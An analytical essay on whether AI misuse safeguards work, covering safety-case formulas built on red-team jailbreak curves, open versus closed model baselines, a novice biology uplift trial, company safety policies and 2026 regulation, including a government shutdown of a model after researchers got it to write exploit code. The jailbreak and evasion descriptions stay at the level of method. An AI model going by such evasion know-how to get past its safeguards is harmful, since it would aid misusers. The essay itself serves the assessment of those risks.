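A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary developer worried about novices.

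The developer's experts first choose a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of one path to harm. They keep the set away from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. A red team then tries to get the model to answer the requests, in any wording and any order. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards).

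Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent on evasion, and its shape shows what an average would hide. If the curve stays flat for 200 hours and then rises sharply, the tester probably found a universal jailbreak, and a quick patch might undo most of the damage. A slow, steady rise means that each request needed its own trick, so there may be no single flaw to patch.

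Testers who keep losing accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their score. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Some ways of doing that are illegal, so experts have to estimate how well those would work.

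The testers also need a reason to try hard. The imaginary developer pays its contractors a bonus for raising the risk estimate, drops those who do much worse than the rest, and hires nobody who owns its shares. Testers may use whatever a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. The developer wants a red team somewhat better than the average novice, so that any error in the curve overstates the danger.

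### The formulas

The curve shows how long evasion takes, but not whether a novice would keep trying for that long. To judge that, experts have to estimate how much time people put into such projects and how their chance of success grows with the time they spend.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts, counted here per year |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt |
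| T | Time a misuser invests in an attempt, which varies between people |
| f_T(t) | Probability density of T, or how common it is to invest time t |
| A_none, A_pre, A_post | The world with no AI assistant, with one that has no safeguards, and with one that has them |
| p_none(t), p_pre(t), p_post(t) | Chance of success for someone who invests time t in each of those worlds |
| R | Expected damage in a given world |
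| U | Uplift, the expected damage that the guarded assistant adds |
| r | Number of requests a person has had answered so far |
| Q | Requests per unit of time that a novice makes when there are no safeguards |
| E(r) | Total time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests, which also varies |

Clymer and colleagues connect these in four formulas, in which the integrals run from zero to infinity:

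U(A_post) = R(A_post) − R(A_none)

R(A_none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R(A_post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The second formula here corrects what must be a slip in the May 2025 paper, which uses p_pre, the success curve for the unguarded assistant, where the definitions require p_none, the curve for no AI. With p_pre, every safeguard that worked at all would produce a negative uplift, wrongly implying that releasing the assistant made the world safer than never building it.

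The fourth formula uses the red team's work. Suppose a novice needs 40 answers and makes ten requests a week, which takes him four weeks without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for those 40 requests takes another eight weeks, his chance of success after 12 weeks with the guarded assistant equals his chance after four weeks with the unguarded one. In this model, the safeguards only delay the answers and don't make them worse.

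Uplift is the risk that the guarded assistant adds to the world. The harm that the safeguards avert is instead R(A_pre) − R(A_post), where R(A_pre) is the same kind of integral using p_pre.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a careful developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. They assume a fixed number of attempts per year. If more people would try with an unguarded assistant, its safeguards avert more harm than the formulas indicate. They also assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The formulas therefore count a ban as lost weeks but leave out arrests, so they undervalue detection. Finally, they treat attempts as independent, although a jailbreak posted online makes evasion easier for everyone at once.

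### When a jailbreak spreads

Clymer and colleagues simulated that last case. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. The risk rises quickly, then levels off at a higher level. With the example settings, the risk still took three months to pass the developer's limit.

The imaginary developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, restricting access. Three months would be enough time to do this.

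The margin is less comfortable than it looks. The three months come from unmeasured example settings, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month promise is arbitrary. The month starts when the developer notices the problem, and a developer may never notice a jailbreak that a few people keep to themselves. Clymer and colleagues also assume that a new jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts, which seems optimistic for one that makes the news.

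Above all, the argument depends on the harm taking a long time to carry out, as with a biological weapon that would take a novice many months to make. It doesn't suit hacking, because an intruder can do the damage in a weekend. Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms as an open question.

They call their approach "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They still prefer it to having no model, but advise caution whenever the conclusion depends on its details. They don't think choosing the most pessimistic value for every unknown solves the problem, because a method that keeps raising false alarms would burden companies needlessly.

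A developer can estimate the share of harm that its safeguards avert, such as "about half", with more confidence than the amount, such as "40 deaths a year". The number of attempts and the damage from each are probably the hardest terms to estimate, and if experts disagree tenfold about both, their estimates of the total harm can differ a hundredfold. But both terms multiply the risk with and without safeguards, so they cancel out when the developer calculates the share.

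### One safeguard, two answers

Clymer and colleagues define A_none as a world in which no AI assistant is deployed, but elsewhere they describe it as a world without the particular assistant under test. This ambiguity was easy to overlook when open models were weak, but the two worlds are now very different because the second contains all the open-weight models.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt some kind of attack. Of these, 60 spend four weeks on it, 30 spend 12 weeks and 10 spend 40 weeks. Evading the closed model's safeguards takes eight weeks.

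| Time invested | People | No AI | Open model | Closed model, unguarded | Closed model, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30 | 1% | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| 40 weeks | 10 | 10% | 22% | 30% | 25% |
| Expected successes | | 1.3 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 3.1 |

The chances in the last column reflect the eight weeks it takes to evade the safeguard. People with four weeks run out of time before they get any help. Those with 12 weeks have four left, so their chance falls to 2 percent, the same as with four weeks on an unguarded model. Those with 40 weeks still have 32, enough for a 25 percent chance.

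If no open model exists, the safeguard cuts the expected number of successful attacks from 7.2 to 3.1 a year, so it averts 4.1. If the open model exists, each person chooses the model that gives the better chance of success. People with four or 12 weeks to spend switch to the open model. The ten most persistent people stay with the closed model and spend eight weeks getting past its safeguards, because this gives them a 25 percent chance of success, compared with 22 percent using the open model. The expected number of successful attacks is then 4.9 a year, so the safeguard averts only 2.3.

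| Time invested | Attacks averted, no open model | Attacks averted, open model available |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 12 weeks | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 40 weeks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All | 4.1 | 2.3 |

The people with 12 weeks account for more than half of the gain in both worlds, although they are fewer than a third of the total. They have enough time to do real damage with a model's help, but not if they lose eight weeks of it. The people with 40 weeks would still have enough time after losing eight, so the safeguard hardly affects them.

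A red team given eight weeks would correctly report that it had broken this safeguard. The safeguard would still prevent more than half of the attacks in the first world and about a third in the second.

In the second world, the safeguard's entire effect on the people with four or 12 weeks comes from the gap between the closed model and the open one. If the open model caught up completely, the safeguard would avert nothing. Because open models are only months behind, the benefit lasts only if the developer renews it with each new model.

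The open model also limits how much a better safeguard could add. Even with a perfect safeguard, people could still use the open model, and an expected 4.6 attacks would succeed. The perfect safeguard would therefore avert 2.6 attacks, up from 2.3 with the imperfect one. Without an open model, it would avert 5.9, up from 4.1. A developer deciding whether to double its spending on classifiers would want to know whether such an open model is available.

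The real outcome is probably somewhere between the two, because only some blocked users switch to other models. If half of the people who would gain by switching did so, the safeguard would avert 3.2 attacks.

Eight weeks is a generous estimate of how long evasion takes. Expert testers have needed between ten minutes and several hours to get around the safeguards on many models, and a novice with a published jailbreak might not need much longer. If evasion took a day, the safeguard would avert almost nothing in either world.

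### Marginal risk, and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with what people already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then works out how much of that harm already happens and which defences already catch it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

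They applied the framework to seven studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies don't show by themselves that open models increase the risk, though their findings aren't necessarily wrong. For example, a study may establish that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen but not check whether the same information is on Wikipedia.

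Kapoor and colleagues also made preliminary judgments that the marginal risk of open models was considerable for fake sexual images of real people and low for automated searches for software flaws. The second judgment now looks outdated. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at such searches with open models, but open models have since become able to write working exploits. The framework is still useful, but anyone who cites its results should check whether they still hold.

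The analyst can choose the baseline, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest closed models as one possibility. They insist that the comparison use real closed models, whose safeguards can be bypassed. This is sensible, because comparing an open model with an imaginary closed model that nobody can jailbreak makes the open model look worse than it should. Similar realism is needed when assessing closed models, since an analyst who ignores open models will overrate a closed model's safeguards.

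In the invented example, the guarded closed model adds 1.8 successful attacks a year compared with a world without AI, but only 0.3 compared with a world that already has the open model. Both figures are correct, and the developer could publish either.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they refer to.

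### How small increments add up

The objection to the post-AI baseline is that it changes with every release, so small increases can add up across successive closed models, as they can across open ones. In the example, the closed model adds only 0.3 because the open model has already raised the total from 1.3 to 4.6.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects especially strongly to justifying each open release by comparing it with the developer's previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

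Some companies have gone further and made a rival's behaviour part of the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to the risk a model adds beyond competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the overall risk of severe harm wouldn't rise meaningfully, announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

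The reasoning is that misusers would use the other model instead. According to Williams and colleagues, this would require misusers to know that the less protected model exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold.

These conditions also hold in the invented example, where everybody knows about the open model and switches to it without difficulty. If some people don't know about it, the safeguard averts more than 2.3 attacks. If people can do more with both models than with either alone, the total will be higher than 4.9, and the safeguard may avert fewer or more attacks depending on which parts of the job it blocks.

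The companies' argument works only if the rival's model is just as capable. In the example, even when everyone switches freely, dropping the safeguard raises the number of successful attacks from 4.9 to 7.2, because the open model is worse than the closed one. A company may find a rival's capability hard to judge from outside. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models, and have a commercial reason to overrate a rival's abilities and underrate its safeguards.

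The baseline should depend on the decision. A developer deciding whether a safeguard is worthwhile should compare the world as it is, including open models, with and without the safeguard. To judge whether the total danger is acceptable, it needs a baseline that stays the same from one release to the next. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the same choice between using a fixed historical standard and measuring the risk that a new model adds.

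Older industries avoid part of this problem by reporting two levels of risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they distinguish the risk before any safeguards from the risk that remains afterwards. An AI developer could also publish both totals, 7.2 and 4.9 in the example, next to the increment of 0.3.

A measure of a safeguard's protective value should give changes in risk as absolute numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) compares heart attacks with shark attacks to show why. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

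### Measuring the unguarded model

The formulas require two success curves that don't depend on safeguards, one for people without AI and one for people with an unguarded model. For common crimes, researchers can start from historical data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses past frequencies, case studies and expert review to estimate how often each step of an attack succeeds without language models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for several kinds of cybercrime, including ransomware attacks on small businesses, then re-estimates each step for criminals who make full use of AI.

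There are hardly any past cases of novices making biological weapons, so researchers have to run experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured roughly how much a model without safeguards helps, though the models' own refusals may still have had some effect.

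The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no protocols or teacher. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. The difference is well within what chance could produce (P = 0.759).

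With only nine successes among 153 people, the trial can't settle much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks proved far harder. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The trial therefore can't show that the two curves are the same, or that safeguards on those models had nothing to prevent.

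Other results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Participants with AI also got further in most tasks, even when they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

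That is far less than the invented example assumes. If AI multiplied every group's chance of success by only 1.4, an unguarded model would raise the expected number of successful attacks from 1.3 to about 1.8, so a safeguard could avert at most 0.5. At the top of the range, the expected number would be about 2.1. On this evidence, safeguards against biological misuse by novices had less harm to prevent in mid-2025 than public discussion suggested.

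That conclusion will go out of date quickly. Much stronger models have come out since the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. The participants also weren't very experienced with AI. They had four hours of training in it, 40 percent of those with access to AI never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. A determined person might use the models better.

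Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt. The participants had a laboratory ready to use, didn't have to buy materials without arousing suspicion, and never had to join the tasks into one continuous process. Half of them came from biological fields, although they had hardly any practical experience. These features raise the success rates of both groups, so it is hard to tell how they affect the ratio between the two rates.

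A larger trial could measure safeguards directly by assigning one group to the internet, one to an unguarded closed model, one to the same model with its safeguards on, and one to the best open model. The results would fill in every column of the invented example. Such a trial would be expensive, because reliably distinguishing a 5 percent success rate from a 10 percent one takes about 430 people per group by the standard calculation, or more than 1,700 in total. Measuring how far participants get through the steps, as Hong and colleagues also did, would need fewer people and might be more practical.

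### What providers could publish

Several of the missing terms are probably sitting in providers' own records.

| Missing term | What a provider could publish |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | How many users pursued the same serious aim for more than two weeks, by kind of harm |
| Time people invest | Days between a user's first and last flagged request, across linked accounts |
| Evasion cost | Red-team curves, including some from beginners, and how long known jailbreaks kept working |
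| Time lost to bans | Days from the first flag to the ban, and from the ban to any return that the provider noticed |
| Value of the model's help | Results of the same tests with safeguards off, with safeguards on, and on the best open model |

The last row would be the easiest to fill, because the tests involve no users. But according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from FAR.AI, companies rarely test their models both with and without safeguards, and what they do report is often too vague to use. Red-team curves for beginners would be nearly as easy to produce, and would show how much longer a novice needs than an expert, which is now guesswork.

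The figures on time would be less reliable. A user whose flagged requests stop may have given up, been banned or moved to another model. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when patients leave a trial early, and they have standard methods for estimating the missing times. But these methods work poorly when the people who leave differ from those who stay, and determined misusers may well be the most likely to leave.

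Providers have a fair reason to withhold some of this information, because knowing that bans usually take nine days, for example, would help someone plan an attack. Yearly figures in broad ranges would reveal much less but still show whether evasion typically takes hours or months.

No provider can publish how many blocked users succeeded with another model, but the police could sometimes find out whether a particular suspect did. When they seize his computer, they could record which models he tried, in what order, and why he gave up on each.

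## Would binding rules work better than voluntary safeguards?

Binding rules could force careless developers to match the safeguards of careful ones and impose duties on the hosts that rent out open models. They would do very little about a person who already has a working model on their own computer. Only defences outside the model, such as DNA suppliers checking their orders, can stop that person.

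### What a voluntary safeguard depends on

While safeguards are voluntary, someone who wants to misuse AI can choose the company with the weakest ones. FAR.AI estimated that finding a jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's extra spending on safeguards therefore protects the public less than it would if its rivals spent as much.

A company can also lose customers if its safeguards are strict. A security tester whose requests one model keeps refusing can switch to a competitor's, so each company has some reason to refuse a little less than the others. If the law made all of them refuse the same requests, none could win customers by refusing less.

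A company can also withdraw its promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. Earlier versions specified which safeguards each level of ability would require, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had to pause or delay training if a model's abilities exceeded what those safeguards could handle, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Version 3.0 dropped that general pledge.

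Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It concedes that this hasn't happened yet.

Anthropic (2026) gave more reasons in its announcement. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. The federal government had made little progress on safety. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that later models would need.

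Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. The promise doesn't cover a close race against a competitor with weak safety measures, which is when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest.

The commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were never as hard as they looked, though the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might. Anthropic issued three more versions by 26 May. It promises to publish each change, but can do so on the day the change takes effect.

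The rewrite changed the safeguards against misuse less than the dropped pledge suggests. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic still plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers on models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Four months after the rewrite, it launched Fable 5 with its strongest safeguards so far. But Anthropic could drop the classifier plan by the same procedure it used to drop the pledge.

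### What the law required in December 2026

The US federal government mostly relies on agreements with companies. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models, up to 30 days before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order focuses on hacking ability, and it states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model (RTTNews, *Trump Signs Order To Promote Advanced AI Innovation And Security*, 2026). Anthropic has offered its safeguards for testing as well as its models.

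MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models, though the government has disclosed little about how the review works. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls it "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses has to take export controls into account.

On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of checks: internal controls on the models, a team that verifies the controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board. The controls cover biological, chemical and cyber threats, and are also meant to keep models from breaking into systems on their own. None of the layers covers hosts that serve other companies' models.

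The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, but it now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the month, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

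On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which appeared in the Federal Register on 2 October. The text published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order puts no duties on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), but it calls for a draft legal definition that could matter if Congress adopted it. On 4 October the president announced a task force due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

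Older laws still apply to AI companies. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised safeguards it didn't run might violate such laws, but one that had promised nothing would presumably face less legal risk, which gives companies a reason not to promise safeguards.

Some states go further than the federal government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. California can also fine a developer that breaks its own plan. But the developer writes the plan and can rewrite it, so California can enforce a commitment only while the developer keeps it in the plan.

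The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, even if they publish the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. These duties fall mainly on developers, not on hosts that run somebody else's model unchanged.

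China regulates services more than models. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must stop illegal output, act against users who break the law and report them to the authorities. This makes account enforcement compulsory, even for a host that serves another company's model. The same rules also require companies to suppress political criticism. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little about someone abroad who downloads a Chinese model.

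| Rule | Binding? | Misuse safeguards | Open releases | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release review, June | No | If the company submits them | Reportedly excluded | No |
| White House accord, September | No | Partly | Only while the developer controls the model | No |
| US order on terminology, September | On federal agencies only | No | No | No |
| California and New York laws | Yes, New York from January 2027 | Through the developer's own plan | If the developer is large enough | No |
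| EU AI Act | Yes | For models with systemic risk | For models with systemic risk | Mostly not |
| China's 2023 rules | Yes | Yes | Not the release itself | For public services in China |

### How the US government switched off Fable 5

Ten days after the June order disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on a single company. On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports.

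NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before any "foreign person", wherever located, could access Fable 5 or Mythos, the less restricted version. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) identifies the legal authority as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

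Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody. The letter had arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, according to the programmer Willison (2026), who ran a script that greeted it about once a minute. The order thus got Fable withdrawn in less than five hours. The administration had reportedly also asked Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily, but the company had resisted, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

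The government's reason for acting is less certain, because the letter didn't give a specific one. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information on. S&P Global reports that the official in charge of export controls declined to confirm or deny Jassy's role when asked about it in Congress.

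Anthropic says that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, and the government's letter contains nothing that would help check its account. If Anthropic is right, the order took Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of people to deny attackers help they could get elsewhere.

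Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

An open-weight developer could have done very little of this. If Moonshot had received such a letter about a model it had already published, it could have closed its download page, and hosts could have stopped serving the model. But every existing copy would have kept working, and a new classifier would have protected only against people who chose to run it. The European Commission has the power to order a withdrawal, but that wouldn't disable existing copies either.

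The order was also a poor template for a permanent rule. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and gets a reply. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company got 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

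### Should the law bind every large developer?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the order but supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts. The company has since called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

The best argument for binding rules is the one Anthropic gave for dropping its own pledge. A company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one, but if the law requires the pause, its rivals must pause too. Binding rules would also improve the closed models with the weakest safeguards, where misusers have the most to gain. Developers already know how to build better safeguards than some of them use, so raising the minimum wouldn't have to wait for new research.

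Regulators would have to decide how much evasion to tolerate. Anthropic warned that recalling models over any narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a severity scale that rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if weaker models really can do the same. A legal standard based on such a scale could let the company handle minor findings and reserve recalls for serious ones, though someone other than the company would have to do the scoring.

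Even a strict law on closed models would have limited effect while blocked users can switch to open ones. A law that also covered open-weight developers could stop them from publishing new dangerous models, but it would not affect people who had already downloaded earlier ones.

### Testing open models and regulating hosts

MacCarthy wants the government to test open models before release and ban those that fail. He agrees that banning all open models would be a terrible idea. He argues that publishing a model's weights doesn't reduce its risks, so it shouldn't exempt the model from testing.

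Regulators can test a copy of an open model with its safeguards stripped out, as OpenAI did before it released its own open model. The test then measures what a misuser would actually have. This addresses the usual objection that testing is pointless when anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by retraining it or by training another model on its answers. That reply is weak because the provider of a closed model can watch for both and cut off the customer.

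He also compares a ban on dangerous models to gun control, which helps even though some criminals keep their guns. But someone with a dangerous model, unlike someone with a gun, can copy it in a few minutes and send it to a thousand people.

His argument about hosts is stronger. People usually get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on machines owned by companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these companies. Someone who has downloaded one of the best open models still needs a machine big enough to run it, and a law could require companies that rent out such machines to check their customers' identities. It could also require hosts that serve models directly to refuse versions with their safeguards removed, run classifiers and ban abusers, much as closed providers do now.

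Host duties could therefore stop some people who have already downloaded a large model. They wouldn't affect anyone with a smaller model that runs at home, or anyone using one of the thousands of private machines that their owners have left open to the internet. Hosts in other countries are another gap, which MacCarthy would try to close by working with China and making safety tests a condition of selling in the US. Checks on what customers run would take away some of the privacy that leads honest companies to rent their own machines.

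*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes stricter conditions for more capable models instead of a single pass mark. In the riskiest fields, developers might eventually give the weights only to verified users. Such weights would no longer really be open, and one careless or dishonest recipient could publish them.

### The case for leaving safeguards to companies

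Companies can change safeguards much faster than legislators can change laws. Anthropic built its new cyber classifier in under three weeks and loosened Fable 5's biology filter within about two months of launch. If a law had locked in the biology filter's design in June, the filter might have kept blocking biologists for years.

Voluntary promises can also spread from one company to others. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better classifiers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such frameworks. The Trump administration favours voluntary commitments. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The chairman of the Federal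 Trade Commission has warned that large companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

These are good reasons to let companies choose their methods, but weaker reasons to let them choose how much protection to provide. A law could set the required result, for example the minimum effort an independent red team must need to get past the safeguards, and let the company choose the classifier. Without such a minimum, a company can keep selling a model that is easy to jailbreak. Leaving the choice to companies also does nothing about people who download a model, since no company is involved in their conversations with it.

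### Defences that don't depend on the model

People who want to keep weights open argue that society should protect what misusers attack or need to buy. Open models let start-ups and schools use AI on their own terms, and let researchers examine it directly. They also let Hugging Face investigate its break-in when closed models refused to help. Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already in circulation, so defences outside the model would be necessary even if nobody published another one.

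Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of DNA orders. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy synthetic DNA. Suppliers that screen compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and, if it matches one, check whether the customer has a good reason to order it. This screening applies regardless of which AI model, if any, advised the customer.

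The evidence on how well suppliers' screening works is discouraging. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped. A buyer who could disguise an order that well would have little need to find a supplier that didn't screen. The test doesn't show how suppliers treat cruder orders, which a novice might be more likely to place, and suppliers have had time to improve since.

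A customer refused by one supplier can also try another. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen orders, says its members account for about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity, leaving about a fifth outside the group. Even if every supplier screened, trying several would improve a buyer's odds. If each supplier had an independent 50 percent chance of catching an order, a buyer who tried five would have a 97 percent chance of getting it through at least one, unless the first supplier to refuse the order warned the others.

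Binding rules would probably do more good with DNA suppliers than with downloaded models. A DNA supplier has an address and has to ship a physical product, so it is much easier to regulate than a file that anyone can copy. The law could require every supplier to screen orders and share records of the ones it refuses, and regulators could check compliance by placing test orders. Foreign suppliers would still be a problem, as would machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

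The equivalent defence against hacking is to fix software before attackers can exploit it. The June order set up a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix vulnerabilities together. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. These organisations probably need the help most, because a fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Attackers can use open models to turn published fixes into working attacks, so a hospital that takes a month to update may be in more danger after the fix comes out than before.

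Banks can limit fraud without knowing who or what wrote the message that deceived their customer. They can delay a large payment to a new recipient, or call the customer on a known number before releasing it. Email services can similarly limit senders, as Gmail began to do with the bulk emailer in Talos's logs. These checks inconvenience honest customers with delays and blocked messages, much as a classifier's mistakes do.

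Some kinds of harm have no such checkpoint. A person who uses a model stripped of its safeguards to write threats or make fake sexual images of a classmate doesn't need a laboratory, an unpatched computer or a bank transfer. The school or the police may be able to act after the victim reports it, but by then other pupils may have seen the pictures.
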